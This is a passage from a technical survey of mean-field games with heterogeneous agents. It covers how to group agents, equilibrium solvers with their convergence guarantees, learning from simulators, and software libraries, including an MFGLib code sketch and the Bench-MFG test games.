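The finite-population bound adds up the groups' sampling errors as if they all pushed in the same direction. In the pricing game, firms respond only to total output, and if the firms are independent, errors in different groups partly cancel. Drawing a line between two kinds of firm in the model doesn't make total output fluctuate any more. The factor of 1.41 is therefore a property of the bound and not of the market. (The cost of a small group is real when others respond to that group specifically, as drivers do to ambulances.)

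*Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) supports this view. It studies systems of n objects that follow fixed rules, such as servers sharing a workload, rather than agents who choose their policies. Earlier theorems required either identical objects or a few classes with many members each. The paper proves that the mean-field approximation has an error of order 1/n even when every object is different and forms its own class. A correction term reduces the error to order 1/n². By contrast, Cont and Hu's bound for groups of one is of order √(N/N) = 1, so it does not guarantee that the error shrinks as the population grows.

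If small groups reduce accuracy only slightly, the main reason to limit the number of groups is computing time. Jacquot, Wan and colleagues (2019) take this view in *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria in Large Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints*. Players in their games choose quantities and don't randomise, so there is no sampling noise. Their error bound has one term that shrinks as the total number of players grows, whatever the grouping, and another that depends only on differences within groups.

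They tested the method on a simulated game in which 2,000 owners of electric cars decide how much to charge in each hour of a day. The price in each hour rises with total demand, which may not exceed a fixed capacity. Owners differ in the energy they need, the hours when they can charge, their preferred charging pattern and how much they mind departing from it. These differences are described by 74 numbers per owner, which they used to cluster the owners by K-means into between 5 and 100 groups.

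Solving the full game took 3 hours and 26 minutes. With 100 groups, the solution took less than a sixth of that time, and the clustering took under ten seconds. Total hourly demand differed from the exact equilibrium by 2% to 5%. The error fell roughly as K^(−0.37), where K is the number of groups, so halving it would take about 6.5 times as many groups. Jacquot and colleagues consider this a hard case because they drew the owners' characteristics evenly from wide ranges, with no natural clusters. They measured error only in total demand, not in individual owners' charging plans.

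### Finding groups from data

All these methods take the parameters as known. A regulator rarely knows every firm's costs, but may observe what firms do and earn. Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2012), in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, find groups from such data for games with a single decision. They calculate the average payoff each agent received from each action, then cluster the agents by applying K-means to these averages. They estimate each group's payoffs by linear regression on the share of each group that chose each action. They repeat the clustering several times and keep the version with the smallest prediction errors.

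Ficici and colleagues then solve a small game between the groups. If one player represented 50 street vendors, moving that player would move all 50, so it might stay where it is even though a single vendor would gain by moving alone. The researchers therefore give each group two players, called twins. Each twin receives the payoff of one agent whose group otherwise behaves like the other twin, and the solution must give both twins the same strategy. A mean-field game avoids the problem similarly, because the representative agent takes its own group's distribution as fixed.

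In the main test, 100 vendors of two types chose between two locations, and the method used data from only 15 rounds of play. Regret is the amount an agent could have gained by always using its best single action while the others played as they did. Average regret was 3.1 with twins and 17.6 with one player per group. When each vendor chose the action that had earned it the most in the data, regret was 64.4.

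Adding agents can make the payoffs easier to estimate, because every agent in a group contributes data, but adding groups makes it harder. With two actions and two groups, the regression has four equations of five terms each, but with three actions and five groups it has 15 equations of 244 terms each. The method also requires every action to be played at least once in every group. The agents in the tests played at random, which ensured variety, but firms that have settled into a routine may never try the alternatives. Average payoffs show how others affect an agent, but not how that agent affects others, so K-means may put a dominant firm in the same group as a small one.

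*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) also covers agents whose types are unknown. Its agents learn the other agents' types from observations, and in three simulated environments they outperformed agents trained to assume that all agents are of the same type.

Errors in estimated parameters limit how many groups are worth having. Suppose θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a modeller estimates each agent's value with a standard error of 0.05. With exact values, going from 6 to 20 groups would reduce the typical distance between an agent and its group's centre from 0.048 to 0.014. With the estimates, the distance falls only from about 0.07 to 0.05, and adding more groups barely reduces it further.

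## How are mean-field equilibria computed?

With the groups chosen, the next task is to solve their mean-field game. Its optimality and consistency conditions are each easy to meet separately, so most solvers alternate between them:

1. Guess a mean field.
2. Find the best response to it by backward induction, from the last time step to the first.
3. Compute the mean field that arises when everyone uses this response, from the first time step to the last.
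4. Return to step 2 with the new mean field.

If a round changes nothing, the solver has found an equilibrium. A single round takes little computation, about 5 million multiplications for 100 states, 5 actions and 50 time steps, but repeated rounds may never converge.

### Why plain iteration fails

On the two roads, A has cost x and B has cost 2(1 − x), where x is the share of traffic on A. If the first guess is an even split, A's cost is 0.5 and B's is 1, so the best response is to take A. When everyone takes A, its cost rises to 1 and B's falls to 0, so the best response is to take B. When everyone takes B, its cost rises to 2 and A's falls to 0, so everyone returns to A. The iteration keeps alternating between everyone on A and everyone on B, and never converges to the equilibrium at x = 2/3.

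Let Γ(μ) be the mean field that arises when everyone uses the best response to μ. Plain iteration, which replaces μ with Γ(μ) in each round, works if Γ is a contraction. This means that, for some κ below 1, the distance between Γ(μ) and Γ(μ′) is at most κ times the distance between μ and μ′ for any two mean fields μ and μ′. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and each round multiplies the remaining error by κ or less.

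This almost never happens with finitely many states and actions, as Cui and Koeppl proved in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A solver that always picks the action with the highest value can return only finitely many policies, so Γ takes only finitely many values. As μ varies continuously, Γ(μ) must either stay constant or jump, and a jump violates every Lipschitz condition. In the two-road example, increasing x from 0.666 to 0.667 changes the response from 1 to 0.

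The only contractions left are games in which the response produces the same population whatever the crowd does. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses one such game as a basic check for solvers. Agents dislike sharing a place with others, but the penalty for moving is so large that they always stay where they are.

Continuous actions can avoid the jump. In the pricing game without stocks or orders, a firm's best output is (p − c₀)/(2c₁), which changes smoothly with the price p. Near the equilibrium, each round reverses the sign of the error and multiplies its size by p/(2c₁σQ), where Q is total supply per firm. With p = 1.5, c₁ = 0.1 and σ = 1/2, this factor is 0.75 if Q = 20, so the algorithm converges, and 1.5 if Q = 10, so it diverges.

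### Averaging over past rounds

The simplest remedy is damping, which moves the population only part of the way towards the latest response:

new x = (1 − λ) · x + λ · (response to x)

With λ = 0.1, the share on A rises from 0.5 to 0.67 in four rounds and then keeps moving between 0.6 and 0.7. A smaller λ narrows this range, but the share takes longer to reach it.

Fictitious play avoids this trade-off by shrinking the step, with λ = 1/(k + 1) in round k. The population is then the simple average of the first guess and all the responses so far. Starting from an even split, the averages are 0.75, 0.5, 0.625, 0.7, 0.583, 0.643 and so on. The response is A in two rounds out of three. After k rounds, the average is within 0.5/(k + 1) of 2/3, which is within 0.005 after 100 rounds.

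The latest response is still "all on A" or "all on B", so agents should instead follow the policy that produces the average population. When agents have states, this policy weights each past response at a given state by the share of the population that reached the state under that response. Suppose 10% of agents reach a junction and turn left under one response, while 30% reach it and turn right under another. The averaged policy then turns left with probability 1/4, not 1/2.

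Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, prove that exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t in a continuous-time version of fictitious play, with any number of groups. They assume that the population doesn't affect how agents move and that rewards are monotone. For one group, monotonicity means that

Σ [r(s, a, μ) − r(s, a, μ′)] · [ρ(s, a) − ρ′(s, a)] ≤ 0, summed over all states s and actions a

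for any two distributions ρ and ρ′ over states and actions, where μ and μ′ are the corresponding distributions over states. In words, rewards fall on average where the crowd grows. If a share d of the traffic moves from B to A, the reward on A falls by d and the reward on B rises by 2d, so the sum is −d² − 2d² = −3d². For the two messaging services, where agents prefer company, it is +2d².

Unlike contraction, monotonicity doesn't limit how strongly agents react, so it applies to the two-roads example. Without monotonicity, fictitious play may never converge. In Cui and Koeppl's tests, fictitious play found the equilibrium of a left-or-right game much like the two-roads example, but it didn't find the equilibrium of an epidemic model.

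### Smoothing the response

Another remedy is to remove the jump itself. Instead of always taking the best action, agents can take better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/η) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/η), summed over all actions b

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. The formula, called the softmax, makes all actions almost equally likely when the temperature η is high and is close to the best response when η is near zero. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomising to the reward. This gives the same formula, but the bonus also changes Q in games with several steps.

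In the two-road example, the smoothed response to x is to take road A with probability 1/(1 + exp((3x − 2)/η)). The table shows where this probability equals x and whether plain iteration converges to that point.

| Temperature η | Share on A | Mean-field exploitability | Plain iteration converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.165 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.105 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.021 | No |
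| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.002 | No |

Cui and Koeppl prove that the smoothed iteration is a contraction above a certain temperature, so its error shrinks by a constant factor per round. For the two roads, their proof requires a temperature above 2, although 0.73 is enough in practice. Choosing a road by coin toss has an exploitability of 0.25, and a solver run at temperature 2 lowers this by only a third. The rest is regularisation bias, which more rounds don't reduce.

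The threshold grows roughly with the square of the number of actions and in proportion to how sensitive Q is to the population. Yardim and colleagues note that all guarantees for learning stationary equilibria by contraction require heavy regularisation. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* that the available condition for finite horizons requires more regularisation as the game gets longer.

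Akbaş and colleagues study stationary games in which agents care about their long-run average reward, so the threshold doesn't depend on a horizon or discount factor. They assume that, whatever an agent does, its next state comes from one common distribution with probability at least β. If the population's effect on the dynamics is weaker than β and the temperature is high enough, the iteration converges geometrically. The condition on β suits games in which agents often start afresh, but excludes those in which an agent's position persists for long.

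Damping and smoothing can also be combined. At temperature η = 0.1, plain iteration cycles, but with damping λ = 0.1 it converges to 0.647, and near the end each round removes almost 80% of the remaining error. The lower temperature leaves much less bias.

Prior descent, which Cui and Koeppl introduced, is meant to remove the bias entirely. It penalises departures from a prior policy q instead of from uniform randomising, so that π(a | s) is proportional to q(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/η). The solver then uses the solution of this game as the new prior and repeats. On the two roads with η = 2, the share on A is 0.545, 0.578, 0.602 and 0.619 after the first four solutions and about 0.66 after ten. The temperature η can stay high enough for every inner iteration to converge.

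There is no general proof that prior descent reaches an equilibrium. In the epidemic model, it lowered exploitability to about 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the best fixed temperature. It also takes a lot of computation, because each new prior requires solving the smoothed game completely.

### Improving a policy gradually

Policy iteration avoids computing a full best response in every round. It calculates the value of each action assuming the agent then follows its current policy, and switches to the action with the highest value. This saves work when finding a best response is slow, as it often is in reinforcement learning. Laurière and colleagues cite a proof that policy iteration converges quadratically under suitable assumptions, which means that the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round. But it still jumps between actions, and on the two roads, where each driver decides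 only once, it is identical to plain iteration and cycles in the same way.

Online mirror descent replaces the jump with a running total. In each round it computes the current policy's mean field and action values Q, and then updates

y(s, a) ← y(s, a) + α · Q(s, a)

The new policy is the softmax of y at temperature 1. Starting from an even split with step size α = 0.5, the share on A is 0.562, 0.600 and 0.624 after one, two and three rounds, and 0.664 after ten. If α is above 3, the updates overshoot and can't settle at 2/3.

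This method uses a softmax but has no lasting bias, because if one action stays better than another, the difference between their totals keeps growing and the worse action's probability goes to zero. At the two-road equilibrium both actions have the same value, so the difference stops changing. Prior descent accumulates values in a similar way but solves for an equilibrium before each update.

Perolat and colleagues prove that the continuous-time version converges, but not how fast, if the game is strictly monotone and the population doesn't affect the dynamics. They measure the distance between the equilibrium policy and the current one, giving more weight to states that agents often reach in equilibrium. The rate at which this distance changes is the sum of two terms. The first is the current policy's reward in the equilibrium population minus the equilibrium policy's, which can't be positive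 because the equilibrium policy is optimal there. The second is negative by monotonicity whenever the two policies differ.

Real solvers take discrete steps, so this proof doesn't quite cover them. *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017) proves convergence with discrete steps of size 1/n, but only for monotone games with convex costs in which agents move without noise.

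*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves that, even without monotonicity, the most an agent could have gained per round by using one fixed policy throughout a run of τ rounds shrinks as 1/τ. This leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator picks one of the policies from the run at random and recommends it to everyone, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation. The guarantee requires a coordinator, so it doesn't hold for a lifted profile in which agents act independently.

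### Solving for the population directly

The remaining methods search for a population instead of a policy. They describe the population by its occupation measure d_t(s, a), the probability that an agent is in state s and takes action a at time t. Dividing d_t(s, a) by its sum over actions recovers the policy. If the population doesn't affect the dynamics, the possible occupation measures are those that satisfy certain linear equations. These require the measure at time 0 to match the starting distribution, and the probability of being in each state at each later time to equal the probability of arriving there.

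For fixed rewards, finding the best d is a linear program. An equilibrium is a d that is optimal for the rewards it produces. *MF-OMO* (2022) combines the optimality and consistency requirements into a single minimisation problem whose solutions are exactly the equilibria. The reformulation needs neither contraction nor monotonicity, but the function to be minimised isn't convex. A solver can therefore get stuck, and is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, as Hu and Zhang (2024) note in *MF-OML*.

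Hu and Zhang use monotonicity to avoid this problem. In their formulation, MF-OMI, d* is an equilibrium if

Σ r_t(s, a, d*) · [d_t(s, a) − d*_t(s, a)] ≤ 0 for every possible d, summed over all times, states and actions

In other words, no other occupation measure earns more at the rewards that d* produces. The solver adds α times the current rewards to d and then replaces the result with the nearest possible occupation measure, a step known as projection. On the two roads, this amounts to

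new x = x + α · (2 − 3x)/2

With α = 0.4, the shares from an even split are 0.6, 0.64, 0.656 and 0.662, and each round removes 60% of the error.

This speed depends on strong monotonicity, which requires the monotonicity sum to be at most −λ times the squared distance between the two distributions, for some λ above zero. The two-road example satisfies this condition, but in rock–paper–scissors played against the population, the sum is exactly zero. Each step there moves at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the solver spirals outwards.

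Hu and Zhang subtract η · d_t(s, a) from each reward, which makes any monotone game strongly monotone. This change adds at most 2Tη to the exploitability of the result, where T is the number of steps. Reaching an exploitability of ε then takes on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² rounds, compared with log(1/ε) for a game that is already strongly monotone.

Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, give a solver that converges to an exact equilibrium without perturbing the game. Each update pulls the solution slightly back towards the starting point, which stops the spiral, and the pull fades over time. If there are several equilibria, the solver finds the one closest to the starting point. The error after k rounds is of order 1/√k, and for some games it shrinks no faster.

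The drawback is the computation needed for the projection. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, d has 25,000 entries, and Aydın and colleagues bound the work for one projection by the cube of this number, about 1.6 × 10¹³, times a factor for the length of the input. Practical solvers are much faster than this worst case, but a round still takes far more computation than a round of online mirror descent.

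The table compares the guarantees. Except for the first row and the smoothed iteration, they assume that the population doesn't affect how agents move.

| Method | Further conditions | Proven speed | Lasting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | Contraction | Constant factor per round | None |
| Fictitious play | Monotone rewards | 1/t in continuous time | None |
| Smoothed iteration | Lipschitz condition, high temperature | Constant factor per round | Grows with the temperature |
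| Online mirror descent | Strictly monotone rewards | Converges in continuous time, no rate | None |
| MF-OMI | Lipschitz, strongly monotone rewards | Constant factor per round | None |
| MF-OMI with perturbation | Lipschitz, monotone rewards | About 1/√k | At most 2Tη |
| Anchored updates | Lipschitz, monotone rewards | 1/√k | None |

Games in which the population does affect movement, such as epidemics, are harder to solve. Magnino and colleagues point out that these games fall outside the usual definition of a monotone game, and that the agent's planning problem changes as the solver updates the population. Aydın and colleagues cite one regularised method that allows such dynamics if the game is strictly monotone. For most models of this kind, a modeller has to try several solvers and check the results. *MFGLib* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python library that includes fictitious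 play, mirror descent, prior descent and MF-OMO.

### Games that no solver handles quickly

Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for both stationary and finite-horizon games if the only assumption is a Lipschitz condition. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class PPAD, and finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is one of them. A fast method for every Lipschitz mean-field game would therefore also solve ordinary games fast, which computer scientists don't expect to be possible. For finite horizons, the result holds even when the population doesn't affect the dynamics and the rewards are linear in the population's distribution.

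Any two-player game can be turned into a mean-field game by splitting an infinite population into two halves, one for each role. Each agent chooses one action and receives that action's average payoff against the other half. Rewards are linear in the population's distribution, and no agent's movement depends on the others. In equilibrium, the shares of each half that choose each action form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players, so this difficulty remains even though taking N to infinity removes the need to track many agents.

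The result concerns the hardest games in the class. It does not apply to monotone games with population-independent dynamics, which the methods above can solve, and a solver may also succeed on a game that no theorem covers. Calculating mean-field exploitability takes little compute, so a modeller can at least check whether a run has succeeded.

### More groups

The computation in each round of mirror descent or fictitious play grows in proportion to the number of groups K, as it does with the number of types, because every group needs its own forward and backward pass. If every group responds separately to every other group's distribution, the number of these interactions grows as K², but this matters only when K is large. When the population doesn't affect movement, each group has its own linear equations, so the solver can project the groups one at a time, and the computation for projection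 grows in proportion to K instead of K³.

Adding groups can also undermine convergence. Perolat and colleagues call a game with several groups monotone if the sum over all groups satisfies the inequality, so effects between groups count too. Suppose cyclists and lorry drivers choose between two roads. Each group's penalty for using a road is the share of its own members there plus b times the share of the other group there. Each group dislikes crowding by its own members, but the game is monotone only if b is between −1 and 1.

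With b = 1.5, there are three equilibria. Both groups can split evenly between the roads, or the cyclists can take A and the lorries B, or the reverse. When the groups use different roads, a cyclist's cost is 1, and switching roads would raise it to 1.5. A model with a single average road user would have only the even split as an equilibrium and would look easy to solve.

Opposite effects between two populations do not break monotonicity. In Perolat and colleagues' predator–prey example, one species gains exactly what the other loses when they meet, so these terms cancel and the game remains monotone.

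### When to stop

A solver stops with some mean-field exploitability ε left, and this adds to the error of the approximation. Hu and Zhang give a bound for identical agents whose movement doesn't depend on the population. If rewards change by at most C_R per unit of distance between distributions, the average exploitability among N agents is at most

ε + 2.5 · C_R · |S||A|T/√N + C_R · |S||A|T/N

Differences within groups add the heterogeneity error described earlier. Once ε is well below the other error terms, further rounds barely reduce the total error. If the population has 100 agents and each could gain 0.05 by deviating from the exact mean-field equilibrium, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 isn't worth the computing time. The same applies to reducing regularisation bias.

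The sum is an upper bound, and the errors can offset each other. After four rounds of fictitious play, the policy for the two roads takes A with probability 0.7, and its mean-field exploitability is 0.07. But among ten drivers, each could gain only 0.003 by switching, compared with 0.033 if all of them followed the exact mean-field equilibrium. With few drivers, a driver's own car makes B less attractive, so a policy that favours A suits them better. A modeller can't count on the errors offsetting each other, but the possibility is a good reason to measure exploitability in the real population before computing a more precise solution.

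### Learning without a model

All these methods use the reward function and the transition probabilities. If only a simulator is available, reinforcement learning can replace backward induction. The usual scheme holds the population fixed while a learning algorithm improves the policy, then updates the population and repeats.

Ocello and colleagues analyse such a scheme, called MF-TRPO, for stationary games with entropy regularisation. It adapts trust-region policy optimisation, a standard method that keeps each new policy close to the last. MF-TRPO needs a simulator that can restart an agent in a random state and move it one step at a time, given its action and any population distribution the learner specifies. This is possible in a traffic simulator but not on real roads, because a city can't impose an arbitrary distribution on its drivers.

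They assume a Lipschitz condition, restarts that cover every state that matters, and dynamics that forget their starting point. They also need a condition on how the population responds when everyone uses the regularised best response. Let G(μ) be the population after M steps of this, for some fixed M. For some C below 1,

⟨μ − μ′, G(μ) − G(μ′)⟩ ≤ C · ‖μ − μ′‖²

The left-hand side multiplies the two differences state by state and adds up the results. The condition is weaker than contraction because it limits only responses in the same direction as the original difference. In the two-road example, more traffic on A leads to less traffic on A in the next round, so the left-hand side is negative and the condition holds at any temperature, even when plain iteration keeps cycling.

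With exact calculations, the optimisation error after L policy updates falls as 1/L, up to logarithmic factors. With samples, reaching an exploitability of ε takes at most 1/ε⁶ interactions with the simulator, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies this bound by about 64. The guarantee is for the regularised game, so the bias from regularisation adds to the error.

Other bounds rely on different assumptions and kinds of access to the game, so their exponents aren't directly comparable. Yardim and colleagues list results for regularised stationary games that range from 1/ε² samples to 1/ε^(4|A|), where ε is the error and |A| is the number of actions. With five actions, halving the error under the second bound takes about a million times as many samples. Akbaş and colleagues show that, in their average-reward games, using a fixed number m of samples per round stops the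 error from falling below order 1/√m. The number of samples per round must therefore keep growing for the solver to converge. Hu and Zhang extend their method to agents who learn while they play, without a simulator.

### Learning what matters about the crowd

A learner also has to find out how rewards depend on the population, and the population's distribution can have a very large number of entries. Often only a few summaries of it matter. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, assume that the distribution ν over states and actions affects agents only through

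m = Σ ν(s, a) · f(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

where f assigns each state–action pair a short list of numbers. The learner doesn't know f and has to estimate it together with the rewards and dynamics.

The test case is a routing game with 5 origins, 5 destinations and two layers of 4 intermediate points. There are 25 trips with 16 possible routes each, so the distribution has 400 entries. But delays depend only on the traffic on each of the 56 road segments, and f records which segments a route uses. If an agent's type is part of its state, f could also count a lorry as two cars.

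Makkar and colleagues work with recorded data from populations that used past policies. A new policy would distribute the population differently, and a deviating agent might visit states that few agents visited before. Their algorithm therefore considers all models that fit the data reasonably well. For each candidate policy, it subtracts a pessimistic estimate of what the policy earns from an optimistic estimate of what a deviating agent could earn. This gives a cautious estimate of exploitability, and the algorithm picks the policy with the smallest estimate.

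The exploitability of the chosen policy is provably bounded if the true model is among the candidates and the data cover both that policy and a good response to it. The bound includes an error from seeing only a sample of each past population. In the routing game, with the same network size and training budget, learning the summary gave better reward predictions and policies closer to equilibrium than methods that didn't fully use this structure. With enough data, it performed nearly as well as methods that had access to the true mean field. Agents in that game make only one decision, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case where a new policy also changes the crowd at later steps.

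## Which software exists, and how do the solvers compare?

Four open-source packages offer solvers for discrete-time mean-field games. MFGLib and OpenSpiel are general libraries, MFAX specialises in games with common shocks and incomplete information, and Bench-MFG is a set of test games for comparing solvers. Nearly all their games assume identical agents. The packages report exploitability in the mean-field game, so it excludes the finite-population error.

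| | MFGLib | OpenSpiel's mean-field module | MFAX | Bench-MFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Finite horizon, finite states | Finite horizon, finite states | Common shocks, partial information | Stationary, finite states |
| Solvers | Fictitious play, mirror descent, prior descent, MF-OMO, MF-OMI | Several, including fictitious play and mirror descent | Two that use known dynamics, three based on reinforcement learning | Eight, from plain iteration to particle swarm |
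| Built on | Python, PyTorch | C++ and Python | Python, JAX, GPU | Python, JAX, CPU or GPU |
| Exploitability | Mean-field, every round | Mean-field | Mean-field, also for each starting state | Mean-field |
| Several populations | No | In one game | No | No |
| Status in 2026 | Journal paper in April | Experimental | Five commits and no release by April | First version in February, since revised |

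JAX is a Python library that compiles numerical code to run fast on graphics processors.

### Three libraries

MFGLib is the easiest to start with. The user supplies a horizon, the numbers of states and actions, a starting distribution, and two functions for rewards and transitions. Each solver returns its policies, their exploitability and the running time. The *Environments* page lists ten ready-made games, including an evacuation, an epidemic and a version of the pricing game. The *Quickstart* page works through the two-road game, with left and right in place of A and B. That game's equilibrium is known, so it makes a good first test of an installation. Guo and colleagues report in their journal paper that Amazon's advertising division has used the library in production and that outside users contribute code.

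OpenSpiel is a much larger collection of games and learning algorithms, and mean-field games are only one module. Guo and colleagues, who wrote a competing library, find the module hard to customise. They also note that OpenSpiel's documentation calls the code experimental and recommends it only for internal use. Unlike the other libraries, OpenSpiel has a predator–prey game in which each species is a separate population.

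MFAX is the newest of the three libraries. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026) introduced it, along with a new solver, in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*. They timed one update of the population in a game with 100 states and 7 actions, which took 0.0003 seconds in MFAX, 0.0054 in OpenSpiel and 0.36 in MFGLib. At these speeds, the population updates alone for 300 rounds of a 30-step game would take about 3 seconds, 49 seconds and 54 minutes, respectively. The difference is large for someone who wants to solve the game many times, but it doesn't show which library reaches an equilibrium first, because that also depends on the solver.

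MFAX gets much of its speed from never storing the full table of transition probabilities. It calculates where the agents in each state can go and moves their share of the population there directly. The code is still new, and the repository, *MFAX* by CWibault, contains three games. Each has one version that updates the population exactly and another that simulates individual agents.

Wibault and colleagues compared five solvers on three games in which a shock hits every agent and agents see only a summary of the population. In one game, agents want to be near a beach bar that may close halfway through the day, but those right next to it when it closes receive a large penalty. They observe their average position, the bar's location and whether it is open, but not the time. Only the two solvers with a memory of past observations learned to move agents away just before the possible closure.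 The paper's new solver, which has a memory and uses the known dynamics, achieved the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in every game. The two solvers that use the known dynamics converged about ten times as fast as the reinforcement-learning methods.

These exploitability figures rank the solvers fairly but overstate their distance from equilibrium. The best response is computed separately for each simulated sequence of shocks, so the deviating agent in effect knows in advance whether the bar will close. No real agent has that knowledge, so even an exact equilibrium can have a positive score.

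### Adding types to the state

MFGLib's pricing game applies one list of five cost coefficients to every firm. To model firms that differ, a user has to make each firm's type part of the state, as described earlier. This takes only a few lines of code in MFGLib, because a state can have several dimensions and the type can be one of them.

The sketch below encodes the game with tolls and rebates, in which each road's travel time equals its share of the traffic. Half of the drivers pay a toll of 0.2 on road A, and the other half receive a rebate of 0.2 there. Drivers differ in no other way, so a driver's type is the whole state.

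```python
import torch
from mfglib.env import Environment

share = torch.tensor([0.5, 0.5])      # half of the drivers are of each type
toll = torch.tensor([[ 0.2, 0.0],     # type 0 pays 0.2 on road A
                     [-0.2, 0.0]])    # type 1 receives 0.2 on road A
stay = torch.eye(2).unsqueeze(-1).repeat(1, 1, 2)   # nobody changes type

game = Environment(
    T=1, S=(2,), A=(2,), mu0=share, r_max=1.2,
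    reward_fn=lambda env, t, L_t: -(L_t.sum(dim=0) + toll),
    transition_fn=lambda env, t, L_t: stay,
)
```

`L_t[k, a]` is the share of all drivers who have type k and choose road a, so summing over k gives the traffic on each road. MFGLib counts time steps from 0 to T inclusive, so `T=1` gives two days of driving. `r_max` is an upper limit on the size of rewards, and only MF-OMO uses it.

With K types, n ordinary states and m actions, the state shape becomes `(K, n)` and the transition tensor has shape `(K, n, K, n, m)`, with the next state first. The user fills the tensor with zeros, then copies each type's transition probabilities into the block `p[k, :, k]`. If agents respond to one group, as drivers do to ambulances, `L_t[k].sum(dim=-1) / share[k]` gives that group's distribution over states.

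Including an agent's type in its state takes more memory. With 100 states and 5 actions, the tensor has 50,000 entries for one type, 5 million for ten types and 500 million for a hundred. The tensor for a hundred types takes about 2 gigabytes, and 99% of its entries are zeros. MFAX avoids this by not storing the tensor. Its macroeconomic game already has a state of this kind, which combines 200 levels of wealth with 5 levels of income. Income moves up or down a level with probability 0.1 each, and setting those probabilities to zero would make it a fixed type.

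For stationary games, Magnino and colleagues assume in Bench-MFG that every policy leads to exactly one stationary distribution. This assumption fails if types never change, because a population that starts with 10% toll payers keeps that share, and so does one that starts with 90%. A solver therefore has to keep the shares of the types at their real values, for instance by always starting its population updates from a distribution with those shares. In a finite-horizon game, the initial distribution `mu0` sets the shares.

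Once the model includes the types, a user can also measure the heterogeneity error by solving the game with the average driver, copying the resulting policy to both types and computing its exploitability in the game above. The averaged policy is a coin toss. As before, each driver could gain half the toll or rebate by deviating, so the exploitability is 0.2 over the two days, whereas it would be zero in the averaged game.

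MFGLib reports only the average exploitability over types, which can hide a small group's gains from deviating. MFAX also returns the exploitability for each starting state, so if the state includes the type, users can see which agents have a reason to deviate.

### Adding the finite population

MFGLib computes the best response against a mean field that doesn't react. To measure exploitability among N agents, the user has to write a simulation around the library:

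1. Give each agent a type and a starting state, using the actual number of agents of each type where this is known.
2. At each step, draw every agent's action from its policy and count the agents to get an empirical version of `L_t`.
3. Pass this tensor to the same reward and transition functions, and move each agent.
4. Find a good deviation for one agent of each type, and compare its average reward with that of the assigned policy.

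The first three steps are easy. MFAX already has a simulator that moves individual agents and recalculates their distribution, and Wibault and colleagues run it with 10,000 agents. But they use it to train policies and still compute exploitability in the mean-field model. The repository has no exploitability measure yet for games that exist only as simulations.

The fourth step is much easier if the population doesn't affect how agents move, because the other N − 1 agents then behave the same way whatever the deviating agent does. The user can simulate them many times and calculate the average reward for each state, action and time, adding the deviating agent's 1/N to the matching entry of `L_t`. Backward induction with these average rewards gives the best response among policies that depend only on the agent's own state and the time, up to sampling noise. For the two-road game, this procedure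 recovers the gain of 1/(3N), which the library's score leaves out.

In an epidemic or any other game where the crowd affects movement, the user must instead train a response in the simulator, which has the limits described earlier. The best response to the mean field takes little computation and can serve as a first candidate.

### Bench-MFG's eight games

Researchers have usually tested each new solver on a few games they chose themselves. Magnino and colleagues built Bench-MFG to compare solvers on the same games, which they group by how the population affects the agents. For each game, they tried a range of settings for each solver and kept the settings with the lowest final exploitability, averaged over four runs. They then displayed the equilibrium that the best solver found.

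| Class | Test game | Effect of the crowd | Best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Walking along seven positions | None | Policy iteration |
| Contractive | Two places with a high switching cost | Small penalty for company | Policy iteration |
| Monotone | Beach bar | Crowding lowers rewards | Mirror descent |
| Potential | Exploring four rooms | Crowding lowers rewards | Mirror descent |
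| Cyclic | Rock–paper–scissors | Each choice beats one other | Policy iteration with softmax |
| Coupled dynamics | Epidemic | More infected agents, higher risk | Particle swarm |
| Coupled dynamics | Crossing a crowded grid | Crowds block movement | Policy iteration with softmax |

The eighth game has two beach bars and agents who prefer to be near others, so it isn't monotone and has more than one equilibrium. Particle swarm found one of them with an exploitability of about 0.00001. This method, which Magnino and colleagues adapted to mean-field games, doesn't use the structure of the game. It starts with many random policies, calculates the exploitability of each, and moves them all towards the best policies found so far.

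Fictitious play converged even in games that aren't monotone, which surprised the researchers because no theorem guarantees it. Mirror descent typically reached the lowest exploitability but was very sensitive to its settings. Plain iteration can't converge in rock–paper–scissors, because everyone switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock.

A game's class can depend on its parameters. In the contractive game, staying put is always best if the switching cost exceeds α/(1 − γ), where α is the penalty for being with others and γ is the discount factor. With a switching cost of 80 and α = 1, this holds for any γ below 0.9875. The researchers also tested a version in which the switching cost and α are both 2, where the condition fails for every γ. They therefore advise testing each game with several sets of parameters and always including plain iteration, because a game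 that plain iteration solves in a few rounds is a poor test of more advanced methods.

### Random games

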